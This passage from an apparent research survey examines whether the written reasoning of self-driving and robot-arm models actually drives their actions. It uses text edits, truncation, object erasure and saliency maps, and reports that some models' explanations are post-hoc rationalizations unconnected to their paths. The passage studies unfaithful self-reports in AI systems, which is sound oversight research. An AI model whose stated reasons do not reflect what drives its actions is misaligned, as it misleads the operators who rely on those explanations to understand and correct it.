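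In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) dealt with this by measuring the path against the lane on the map that it follows most closely. They asked four language models to judge whether paths matched the text, and scored the models from 0 to 1 on a measure that rewards catching mismatches and penalises false alarms. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when given only raw coordinates, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when also given the position relative to the lane. Manalu and colleagues describe no such correction, so bends in the road may account for some of the contradictions they counted.

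Speed is also ambiguous. "Maintain speed" means something different at 50 kilometres an hour than when the car has almost stopped and needs to get going again. Nguyen and colleagues therefore translate each sentence and each movement into a set of plausible actions that depends on the car's current speed, and count a match if the sets overlap. They also give every metre of road equal weight, because otherwise ten seconds at a red light would count five times as much as two seconds of cruising. Timing can still cause mismatches, for instance when a car brakes early and then crawls towards a crossing while its text still reads "slow down".

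With a robot arm, researchers can compare the stated intention with the gripper's movement. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, searched a model's text for an intention to grasp or release something, then checked whether the gripper's fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the matching direction during the next ten small movements. Movement in the opposite direction contradicts the stated intention. A lack of movement is harder to interpret, because the arm may still be on its way to the object.

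### Rewriting the reason

To test whether the text has any influence, researchers change it and keep the scene the same. Nguyen and colleagues note that Lanham and colleagues had already tested language models in 2023 by inserting mistakes into their chains of thought or cutting them short. In the driving version, the model writes its reason as usual. The researchers then replace it with other text, have the model process that text as though it had written it, and let it produce a path. With Alpamayo, they also have to recalculate the numbers stored for each word.

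Manalu and colleagues made five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision | "Nudge left" becomes "nudge right", and the truck changes sides |
| Negate it with a template | A stop for a pedestrian becomes a clear road with no need to stop |
| Borrow a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating behind another car |
| Replace the text with filler | Full stops and line breaks of the same length |
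| Delete the text | Nothing |

A language model wrote the first kind of edit, and a different one checked that the new sentence really stated a different decision.

Some driving models do not allow such an edit. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its path planner does not receive the written reasoning. The test is unnecessary in that case because the text could not have affected the path.

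A path can move after an edit for reasons unrelated to meaning, so researchers need controls. Many models generate a path from random noise, so two runs on identical text can give different results. Manalu and colleagues therefore compare only runs that start from the same random seed. They also test the model on a paraphrase of the text. If the path moves as far after a paraphrase as after an edit that reverses the decision, the model is reacting to changes in wording in general.

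Inserting text may itself disturb a model. To rule this out, Nguyen and colleagues re-inserted each model's original reason through the same procedure. The two Alpamayo models produced exactly the same path as before, and ORION's path differed by less than 2 millimetres.

In some set-ups, re-inserting a model's own text changes its action even though the wording stays the same. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model that controls a robot arm. The next movement changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of the largest component of the arm's shift in position (0.092). A disturbance of that size could easily be mistaken for a small effect of meaning. They checked only one moment and did not measure whether the disturbance affected the robot's success. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of the edit removes much of the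 disturbance, because both texts are inserted in the same way.

No control fully solves the problem of unrealistic text. Tang and colleagues warn that an edit must not put the model into a state that is implausible or unlike anything in its training. A sentence borrowed from another scene has natural wording, but it still contradicts the images. A model trained only on reasons that fit the scene might follow the false sentence, ignore it, or do something erratic that follows from neither the words nor the images. Its response may therefore reveal little about how it uses its text in ordinary driving.

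### Is it the meaning or just the presence of text?

A model may need some text before it can act properly, even if it doesn't use the text's meaning. Deleting the text and replacing it with filler both help detect this. Nguyen and colleagues also tried shuffling the words of a reason, which keeps its vocabulary and length but destroys its meaning, and, separately, filling the space with one word repeated many times. ORION planned to slow down about as much after the shuffled text as after the original.

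No single edit can settle the question, but the pattern across several of them can narrow it down. In an idealised case, the path would move as follows:

| What the path depends on | Paraphrase | Different decision | Filler | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the text | Little | A lot | Varies | Varies |
| Familiar wording, whatever it means | Little | Little | A lot | A lot |
| Having something in the space | Little | Little | Little | A lot |
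| Nothing in the text | Little | Little | Little | Little |

The first row includes "varies" because a model that loses its text still has its images and may reach the same decision from them. Real models can also mix these patterns. And if a model has always written a reason before acting, a blank is as unfamiliar an input as a false sentence, so a large reaction to deletion may only be a response to unfamiliar input.

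### Working out the size of the effect

Manalu and colleagues measure how far a path moves by its average displacement, which is the average distance in metres between matching points on the old path and the new one. They then subtract the effect of the paraphrase in the same scene:

text effect = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase

If changing the decision in a model's text moves the path by 0.9 metres in one scene, and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, that scene contributes the difference, 0.7 metres, to the average. For Alpamayo 1.5, this difference averaged 0.639 metres across scenes.

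It is hard to judge from this number alone whether the effect is large. One model may plan long, fast paths that shift by metres at the slightest change, while another may barely react to anything. The researchers therefore use each model's response to blank camera images as a yardstick. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres, so

0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.195

Changing the decision in the text thus moved the path a little over 19% as far as removing all camera images did. The result is similar for the path's end point alone, which moved 2.093 metres when the decision changed and 9.26 metres when the images were removed, a ratio of about 23%.

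The percentage is more useful for comparing models, since the same displacement means more in a model that reacts weakly to everything, than for measuring the text's share of a decision. The text does not necessarily account for 19% of the decision, because the effects of text and images need not add up to a whole. Blank cameras also put the car in a situation unlike its training, and if the model writes a new reason when the images disappear, the change in text causes some of the 3.28 metres.

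An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. An average shift of 0.639 metres could mean that every path moved by that much, or that one in ten moved by more than 6 metres and the rest did not move. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator, because in the second case the text would usually have no effect on the path but would occasionally shift it into another lane.

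The size of a displacement also doesn't show which way the path moved. If the text changes from "nudge left" to "nudge right", a path that shifts half a metre further left gets the same score as one that shifts half a metre to the right. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the car's planned forward travel increased or decreased after text about a pedestrian or an instruction to accelerate. Karnik and colleagues similarly measured how much closer a robot's hand came to its target. In their tests, altering the text often changed the gripper commands but had no detectable effect on how close the hand came, whether the new text was true, false or gibberish.

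Each of these figures comes from either a one-step test or a test that follows the changed actions to the end. In a one-step test, the car keeps to its original course while the researchers record the path it would have taken with a different reason. If the car follows each altered path, small changes accumulate and it soon encounters different scenes. The second method is closer to real driving, but after a few seconds the researchers are no longer comparing two reasons for the same situation.

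### Forcing the action early

Another test leaves the words alone and stops the model partway through them. Duan and colleagues developed it for Fast ECoT, their faster version of the robot arm model that writes notes before each movement. They let the model write only the first *i* of its *N* steps and made it output a movement, *A*<sub>i</sub>, straight away. They compared this with *A*, the movement it made after all its notes:

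*AF*<sub>i</sub> = ‖*A*<sub>i</sub> − *A*‖<sub>1</sub>

The right side adds up the absolute differences between the numbers that describe the two movements. Duan and colleagues call the result action faithfulness. If the robot would have moved its arm 2 centimetres to the right before writing any notes, and chooses the same movement after writing them all, the score is 0 and the notes made no difference. A high score means the notes written in between changed the movement.

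Duan and colleagues measured this over 1,000 steps in simulation and found notably low scores when the model had written no reasoning. On average, then, the arm would have moved in nearly the same way without the written reasoning. They think this is probably because they built the model from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing anything first. Scores were also generally lower for the version that sends movements to the arm while its reasoning updates in the background.

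The higher scores for half-finished notes are odd because they imply that a few notes moved the action away from where it would end up and the remaining notes moved it back. Perhaps the model had not learned to act on incomplete notes, in which case the score partly measures how much the interruption disturbed it. A high score also can't show that the meaning of the later notes mattered, since the test never changes what they mean. And the notes could still be useful despite a low score early on, if they would have corrected the arm in a rarer situation that the average hides.

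### When the text and the images agree

A model's text can influence its action even if deleting the text changes little. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did, but changing the decision stated in the text had more than a hundred times the effect. This is probably because the images usually lead the model to the decision it would have written down, so it doesn't need the text.

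One way to test this is to make the text the only source of some piece of information. Trinh and colleagues used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the images can't reveal which task the robot should do. They corrupted the instruction, for example by changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the robot wrote its reasoning from the corrupted instruction. In the other, they gave it the same corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with what it would have written at that moment if the instruction had been correct.

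This replacement raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, which suggests that the reasoning did more than repeat what was in the images. Text can therefore convey the goal when nothing else does. Corrupting only the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points, so the robot may depend on the text less when the instruction is intact.

Karnik and colleagues ran their substitutions on the same robot arm model, DeepThinkVLA, with correct instructions, and found no significant change in success. With 100 episodes for each kind of text, they could rule out effects larger than about 10 points but not smaller ones. A test on tasks where the scene already makes the goal obvious will tend to find little effect, even if the model relies on its text in other tasks.

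Researchers can also make the text contradict the images. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in the road and inserted the claim that the road was clear. Whether the car stopped depended on how conspicuous the obstacle was. Such a result applies only to the obstacle and position tested, so a model that ignores a false sentence about a stopped car may still act on one about a pedestrian at the kerb.

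### Taking the object out of the picture

To test whether the pedestrian caused the car to slow, researchers have to change the scene, which none of these edits does. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object named in a model's reason, then let the model write a new reason and plan a new path.

To erase the object, software first locates it and traces its outline through every frame and camera view, and people correct the outlines. Another program then fills in the background. The researchers chose one that also removes shadows and reflections, because the glow of a car's tail lights may remain on the road after the car is erased. They discarded scenes where such clues remained. For Alpamayo 1.5 alone, they edited 1,332 images to remove 157 objects.

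Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes instead of removing objects. They then checked whether the text and the path each changed in response to the hazard, and whether the text gave the hazard as the reason. Adding a hazard clearly calls for a different action, which removing an object often doesn't do. For example, a car should stop at a red light whether or not a pedestrian is crossing, so an unchanged path after the pedestrian is removed doesn't show that the model had ignored the person.

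The car's recorded speed also complicates the test, because some planners rely heavily on it. Manalu and colleagues did not change it, so a car that had already begun to brake for a pedestrian might keep braking after the pedestrian disappeared from the images.

A thorough version of this test would also remove objects that should not matter. Chembu and colleagues sort the objects in a scene into three groups. An object is active if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, has no effect yet but could have one within half a second. A distractor, such as a van parked out of the way, has no plausible effect. If removing the van changes the car's path as much as removing the pedestrian does, the model is probably reacting to the editing. But these labels describe what affected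 the car in the original recording, and a model driving through the same scene may respond to something else.

Even a perfect result would not show whether the text affected the path, because the model can change each separately. In the car with two unconnected programs, erasing the pedestrian would mean that the commentary program no longer mentions a pedestrian and the steering program no longer slows the car, although neither program influences the other.

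## What have these tests found in driving models and robot arms?

The results differ widely between driving models. ORION's path depends on its text but hardly at all on what the text means. The meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text does affect its path, though studies disagree about how much. In robot arms, the text has its clearest effect when it contains information missing from the camera images.

### ORION

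Nguyen and colleagues ran ORION and two versions of Alpamayo in CARLA, a driving simulator, on short routes with a single hazard each, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a red light. ORION's words matched its driving best. Its stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down agreed with its planned speed at least 74% of the time for every hazard and distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% when a car blocking the lane was 10 to 20 metres away. The researchers think this was mainly because Alpamayo braked early, so it was already crawling while still stating that it intended to slow down.

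They then replaced ORION's text as it drove along an empty street. When the new text described a pedestrian blocking the lane, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5, and braked at about one step of the drive instead of 20. Text about an animal or a red light had the same effect. Of the hand-written texts, only one that recommended accelerating made ORION brake more than usual.

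The researchers also tried a passage that ORION had written on an earlier drive, and this one did slow the car down. The passage mentioned a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but its advice was to maintain speed and follow the lane. They inserted the passage at every step, then tried the same words in random order, and then the single word "depicts" repeated to the same length.

| Inserted text | Steps at which the planned path got shorter | Average change in distance planned for the next 3 seconds |
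|---|---|---|
| ORION's own passage | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The researchers chose "depicts" because further tests on the passage had shown that this word strongly influenced the path. Repeating it three times in each answer lengthened the path by 0.23 metres, while repeating it 150 times shortened the path by 3.7 metres. ORION's planner therefore responds to something about the text, perhaps its length or certain familiar words, but not to the advice in it. Unfamiliar images can't explain this, because ORION's training data came from the same simulator.

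ORION's words probably match its driving so well because both respond to the same images, like the two unconnected programs in the previous section. The match did not make the text accurate. With a pedestrian in the lane, ORION's text mentioned things that weren't there in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance. The researchers also checked 126 outputs by hand and found that 14% contradicted themselves.

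Manalu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using recordings of real roads. The table shows how much farther each of their edits moved the path, on average, than a paraphrase did, as a percentage of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model (set of recordings) | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
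| ORION (DriveLM) | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

Rewriting ORION's decision changed its path no more than a paraphrase did, although meaningless filler did change it. This comparison is less fair to ORION than it looks, because the researchers edited only the justification that follows its recommended action, not the recommendation itself. A planner that relied on the recommendation would probably not have changed course much. But when Nguyen and colleagues replaced all of ORION's text, including the recommendation, it still did not respond to the meaning.

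### AutoVLA

AutoVLA's path also depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. Deleting the text had the largest effect in both sets of recordings, and filler had the second largest. Rewriting the decision had a smaller but not negligible effect, so the model seems to use some of the meaning.

The test may underestimate how much AutoVLA's decisions depend on its written reasoning. The edits replaced Alpamayo's whole sentence, but only the part of AutoVLA's reasoning that gives the reason for the action. AutoVLA's description of the scene and of other road users therefore still supported the original decision. Its strong reaction to deletion may be partly due to unfamiliar input.

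Even so, AutoVLA usually went the way its text indicated. When the text specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) in one set of recordings and 66 of 74 (89%) in the other. The most likely explanation is its navigation instruction, since "turn left" can shape both the text and the path without the text affecting the path. In the first set, the paths accompanied by "left" and "right" ended about 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many were turns at junctions.

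An operator could therefore use AutoVLA's text to predict which way the car will go, but the same record gives little reason to believe the explanation that comes with the prediction.

### Alpamayo 1.5

In the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 responded sensibly when Nguyen and colleagues inserted new text. On an empty street, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian or a stationary car shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres. A sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effects were in the same directions on a second, suburban route.

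These small changes added up when the car followed the altered paths. After 5.9 seconds of text about a stationary car, the driven car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, about a third of the route. The sentence about accelerating had no clear effect over the same time.

On the suburban route, Alpamayo got stuck in all four attempts when it wrote its own text, which described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced this text with the sentence about accelerating, the model finished the route every time. This suggests that the false text was part of the reason the car got stuck.

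Text could also override what the cameras showed. The car always stopped for an obstacle when it generated its own text, but it didn't always stop when the researchers kept inserting a sentence saying the road was clear.

| Obstacle | Runs in which the car hit it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

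Four runs each are too few to interpret the difference between the two pedestrians, but the stopped car clearly produced a different result. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can prevail when an obstacle is visually faint, but not when the obstacle dominates the image.

The researchers describe the size of these effects as an upper bound. Alpamayo learned from recordings of real roads, so it probably interprets simulated images less well, which gives the text more influence. The researchers expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads, but not the same size.

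Manalu and colleagues found moderate effects on real recordings of the kind Alpamayo normally uses. All three ways of changing the decision moved the path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Because all three had similar effects, the result is unlikely to be due to the wording of any one edit.

Both groups found weaker or less consistent effects in the earlier version, Alpamayo-R1. In the simulator, sentences about stopping shortened its planned distance by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the later version's reinforcement learning, but the language model and training data also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

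Chembu and colleagues found that replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had no effect on the path it produced. They used a single recorded scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light at an open junction, and tried five alternatives: be cautious because a pedestrian is approaching, brake hard for a red light, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. The five paths lay on top of one another, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the car's recent movements, or both.

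### Why the studies of Alpamayo disagree

The difference in setting explains some of the disagreement. The simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it on empty roads or with one obstacle, where there were few cues besides the sentence to affect its plan. Manalu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of real events, many of which presumably left little doubt about what to do. It is hard to say how much the simulator inflated the effect, because one group measured the distance planned for the next two seconds and the other measured the average shift of the whole path in any direction.

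Strong visual evidence could explain why the test had no effect in the green-light scene. The junction was also open and the car was already accelerating, so the images outweighed the text about as strongly as they did with the stopped car.

But that can't explain why the five texts still made no difference when the researchers hid the images and the car's movements. Without that information, a model that uses its text at all should have drawn different paths for different texts. OpenREAD, another driving model they tested on the same scene, did so, and its five paths spread out once it could no longer use the images. Either Alpamayo 1.5 ignores its text in that situation, or the replacement text never reached the part of the model that draws the path. Chembu and colleagues don't mention checking for the second possibility. Re-inserting the model's own text, as Nguyen and colleagues did,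 wouldn't have been enough, because the path should stay the same whether or not the text gets through. A better check is to confirm that the numbers the model stores for each word change after the text is replaced.

The researchers also judged this experiment from plots, using descriptions such as "no effect" and "some effect". A shift of 0.4 metres, the size found in the simulator, would be easy to miss on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

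Two larger studies, using different images and different methods of inserting text, found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5's behavior. A null result from one scene is weak evidence against them, but it does suggest that the text makes no visible difference in some ordinary situations.

### Is an endpoint fair to a small nudge?

The most damaging result for Alpamayo 1.5 is that its path ended on the side named in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%), about the rate expected by chance. At the median, paths that went with "left" and "right" ended 0.01 metres apart. Alpamayo-R1 was also close to chance, at 59 of 121 scenes (49%).

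However, a model that did exactly what it wrote could also get this score. Many of Alpamayo's sideways decisions are small moves within a lane, such as "nudge right" to pass a stopped truck. The car might move half a metre to the right, pass the truck and return to the centre of its lane, all within the 6.4 seconds that the path covers. The path would then end where it would have ended without the nudge. Whether that endpoint counts as left or right would depend on tiny differences or on the bend of the road, so about half of such scenes would count as contradictions even though the car carried out the nudge.

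A nudge that lasted until the end of the path would also be hard to detect in any one scene, because a gentle bend can shift the endpoint by 10 metres, as the previous section explained, and the nudge might be only half a metre. AutoVLA's stated directions mostly seem to involve much larger movements, so the endpoint is a reasonable measure for AutoVLA but a poor one for Alpamayo. The gap between their scores is therefore weak evidence of which model's text is more faithful.

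Comparing two paths through the same scene is fairer, because the bend affects both equally. In an example from Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. After the researchers erased the truck from the images, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. This is better evidence of a disconnect than the endpoint score, though it is only one case.

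Alternatively, Alpamayo's text may affect its speed more than its steering. Nguyen and colleagues tested only speed and found clear effects, while Manalu and colleagues' endpoint comparison tested only steering and found no effect. Their edits changed the stated speed, the stated direction or both, and the average displacement combines the results. Splitting that displacement into a part along the road and a part across it would show whether the text affects both speed and steering.

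### Changing the scene

Researchers got mixed results when they changed the scene to test whether the object named in the text affects the path.

When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text consistently stopped mentioning it. This held for AutoVLA and both versions of Alpamayo. This is encouraging because a model that wrote "pedestrian" at every crossing, whether or not one was there, would have failed. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text, as the truck example shows.

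Foutter and colleagues added hazards to 66 scenes and tested Alpamayo 1.5 on them. The model's text was appropriate to the hazard 17% of the time, and its path was appropriate 15% of the time. In fewer than 5% of cases, both were appropriate and the text gave the hazard as the reason. In one scene with a cyclist, the text indicated that the car would yield, but the path had the car steer without slowing down.

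If the text and the path had responded independently, both would have responded in about 2.6% of scenes, or roughly two scenes. Both actually responded in three, which is too small a difference to show whether the responses were connected. The low scores may also be partly due to the AI-generated hazards, which were unlike anything in the model's training.

The same researchers looked at whether training that improves Alpamayo's driving also improves the reasons it gives. They used 200 samples to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version predicted the human driver's path more accurately.

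The later version's steering improved most reliably when its text was also better than the earlier version's. But steering also improved when the earlier text was better, and when the two texts were similar and neither fitted the scene. When the two texts were similar, speed predictions improved about equally whether or not the texts fitted the scene. The model could therefore learn to drive better without learning to give better reasons. Some of these comparisons rest on few cases, because the 200 samples were divided among several categories.

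### Answering questions about causes

Chembu and colleagues asked their 13 models 7,285 questions about driving decisions such as braking, and found no correlation between how well the models answered and how accurately they predicted paths. UniDrive-VLA predicted paths best, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. The general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2 answered best, at 70.6%, but came fifth on paths.

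Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth most accurate paths but answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, worse than the 45.8% expected from guessing. It also scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which comes from the same family as the language model Alpamayo was built on. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding Alpamayo for agreement between its text and its driving tied its reasoning to ordinary driving patterns. They base this on a comparison of only three models with different rewards, and did not retrain any to test it.

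Some of these low scores may be due to the format of the answers, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't read it. ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong, which the researchers attributed to a formatting failure. Alpamayo normally writes one sentence about its own driving, so it may have become worse at answering questions without losing whatever it had learned about causes.

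For 1,000 of the questions, the researchers also asked the models what path the car would have taken if the scene had been different, such as if the light had been red. ORION gave essentially the same path as before 98.7% of the time. WiseAD did best, changing its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. However, the images still showed the original scene, and relying on camera images over a text description is not obviously a fault in a driving model.

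Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same in only 34% of these cases. This casts doubt on the conclusion from the green-light scene that text never affects its path. The comparison is rough because most of these questions were about the previous two seconds instead of the next three, which alone could have changed the answer.

### Reasoning that changes decisions without explaining them

Text can also change a model's decisions in a consistent way that has little to do with what is in front of the car. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained two versions of each of five small general-purpose vision-language models on videos of road accidents. One version described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going. The other described the scene, wrote a counterfactual about how the accident would not have happened without its cause, and then chose.

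Writing counterfactuals made most of the models more cautious. When stopping was correct, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, chose to stop 45.7% of the time, up from 21.7%. When it should have kept going, it did so 45.1% of the time, down from 59.3%. On ordinary driving videos with no accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%. The shift remained after reinforcement learning.

If the extra caution came from understanding the accident, hiding its cause should have changed the model's decision more often than hiding something irrelevant. It did not:

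| What the researchers hid | Decisions that changed, without counterfactuals | Decisions that changed, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| The object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| An irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Part of the background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

People who took the same test mostly changed their decisions only when the cause disappeared. Maps of the image regions the models relied on also looked much the same with and without counterfactuals.

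This caution could make a model look better on a standard test. In a separate experiment on ordinary driving, a model trained with counterfactuals moved at least 0.3 metres sideways in 3.1% of scenes, versus 8.9% for one trained without them. Most recorded driving is straight, so a model that rarely steers can achieve a low average error. Better driving scores after adding counterfactual reasoning are therefore poor evidence that the model reasons about causes.

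Oh and Lee mostly compared different trained models instead of editing the text of one, and they did not test ORION, AutoVLA or Alpamayo. Their results still show why finding that text affects decisions is not enough. If a sentence about a pedestrian makes a car more cautious everywhere, the sentence does not explain why the car braked in a particular place.

### Robot arms

Evidence that a robot's text can control its actions came earlier for arms than for cars. In Zawalski and colleagues' 2024 work on embodied chain-of-thought, one correction from a person raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. These corrections gave the robot information it had lacked or got wrong.

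Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by using only text that the model could write itself. In their experiment, described in the previous section, DeepThinkVLA received a wrong instruction but the right reasoning. Each row of the table covers 600 simulated attempts at ten tasks.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
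| Wrong | What it would have written if the instruction had been correct | 59.3% |

Restoring the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost, and success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. Neither the images nor the instruction revealed the right goal, so this is the strongest evidence in these studies that a model acts on the meaning of its own reasoning.

A gap of 38.0 points remained. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points before running the experiment, so the reasoning mattered less than they expected. The wrong instruction probably influenced the arm directly, through the lower path in the diagram of the earlier section. They add that the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning could have caused some of the failures, as could the way they inserted the reasoning. The 47.8 points also combine two effects, because the replacement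 both removed wrong reasoning and supplied correct reasoning. Testing the robot with no reasoning would separate them.

Robot arms differ in whether they follow their instruction or their reasoning when they conflict. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another model, GraspVLA, in which the two described different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the task in its reasoning in 94% of trials and never the one in its instruction. Correct reasoning can rescue an arm that depends on its reasoning, but wrong reasoning can also misdirect it.

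In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a vision-language model receives a long task, such as arranging blocks in a V shape, and writes out its reasoning followed by a short instruction, such as "move the red block left". A separate controller, which the researchers keep frozen, turns that instruction into movements. The controller can observe the blocks but isn't given the V-shape goal, so it depends on the written instruction to work toward it.

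The researchers trained the language model on examples of reasoning from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, without example reasoning, to reward it for instructions that matched an expert's. In simulated block arranging and grocery packing, the resulting systems did better than ones trained to imitate only the expert's instructions. Wu and colleagues also varied how much the model could reason before acting, and concluded that the reasoning itself contributes to success.

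The design guarantees that the instruction affects what the robot does, but not that the reasoning before it affects the instruction. The language model could choose "move the red block left" from the image and write a justification that played no part in the choice. The reward also depends partly on whether the reasoning explains why the instruction is appropriate, and a good rationalization would do that too. An operator can be confident that the controller received the short instruction, but less confident that the reasoning led to it.

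### Where the image leaves the goal open

Trinh and colleagues' results on other tasks suggest when a robot arm's reasoning will affect its actions. They kept the instruction correct but put the wrong object names in the arm's reasoning, then measured how much the success rate fell in four groups of ten tasks.

| Group of tasks | What the image leaves open | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals in one scene | The goal itself | 19.3 points |
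| Moving one of two identical bowls | Which bowl | 6.2 points |
| Long tasks in nine scenes | Little, since the scene mostly fixes the task | 4.7 points |
| Putting an object in a basket, in ten scenes | Which object, though each task has its own scene | 3.2 points |

The reasoning mattered about three to six times as much when the image could not reveal the goal. Four groups are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers did not report a statistical test of this comparison. If the pattern holds, it would help explain why Karnik and colleagues, who gave the same model correct instructions, found no significant effect from changing its reasoning.

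Some of the driving results fit the same pattern. Text overrode Alpamayo 1.5's cameras when a pedestrian stood near the kerb, but not when a car filled the lane. OpenREAD's text affected its path only after the images were removed. ORION does not fit the pattern, because the meaning of its text did not affect its path even on an empty road. Alpamayo 1.5's result in the green-light scene does not fit either, if the replacement text actually reached the model.

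A self-driving car usually needs text less than a robot arm does. The road, the traffic and the navigation instruction mostly determine what the car should do, so a sentence about a pedestrian in plain view probably has little effect. The sentence matters more when the pedestrian is half hidden at the kerb and the images don't show clearly whether the car should stop. An error in the text is then more likely to cause a driving error.

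## Can the inside of a learned policy be read directly?

Many learned policies produce no text, so researchers can't test them by editing written reasons. They can instead measure which parts of an image affect the policy's actions, copy the policy into a simpler form, pick out revealing moments of its behaviour, or examine the numbers it calculates between image and action. These methods avoid the risk of a misleading written rationalization, but people still have to interpret the results and often read too much into them.

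### Maps of the pixels that matter

A saliency map is a heat map, laid over a camera image, of how strongly each pixel influences an action. One way to make one, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), is to blur a small spot in the image, run the policy again and measure how much its output changes. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) gives the score for a spot at position (*i*, *j*) as

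*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π(*X*′<sub>i,j</sub>) − π(*X*)‖²

Here *X* is the original image, *X*′<sub>i,j</sub> is the image with that spot blurred, and π(*X*) is the list of probabilities the policy gives to its possible actions. Suppose a car's policy gives braking a probability of 0.8 and keeping its speed 0.2. If blurring a pedestrian changes both to 0.5, the pedestrian's score is ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09. If blurring a tree changes them only to 0.79 and 0.21, the tree's score is 0.0001. Other methods use the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly.

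Each score comes from a real intervention, so the map is evidence about pixels, but people tend to use it as evidence about what the policy has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about learned agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such claims by changing the situation in a video game instead of blurring the picture. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the map highlighted a gap in the wall, which fits the popular story that agents learn to aim for gaps. If the story were right, the highlighting should have followed the gap when the researchers moved it, but its strength varied with the gap's position. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Replacing the score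 with false ones hardly changed the highlighting, but it made the agent play worse by differing amounts. The map also seemed to highlight enemies more as they came closer to the player, but measurements showed almost no relationship between distance and highlighting.

These tests show that the saliency map was poor evidence for the story about the Breakout agent. They measured the map's highlighting, not the agent's aim, so the agent may still respond to gaps. They also covered only two games and one way of training agents. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

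Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most studies still made maps for a single agent at a few moments and interpreted them by eye. In driving, *TuringPAI* (2026) compares maps for two versions of a model and notes that one highlights a vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly. The paper says only that this may indicate an additional cue for the planned path, and a map can't support a much stronger claim.

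*See like a Robot* (2026) makes better use of such a map by testing it. The map suggested that a robot arm relied on the positions of the target object and the arm itself. When the researchers hid both from the policy, its success rate fell. When they hid equally large areas elsewhere, the arm still succeeded about 52% of the time, so missing data alone did not explain the fall.

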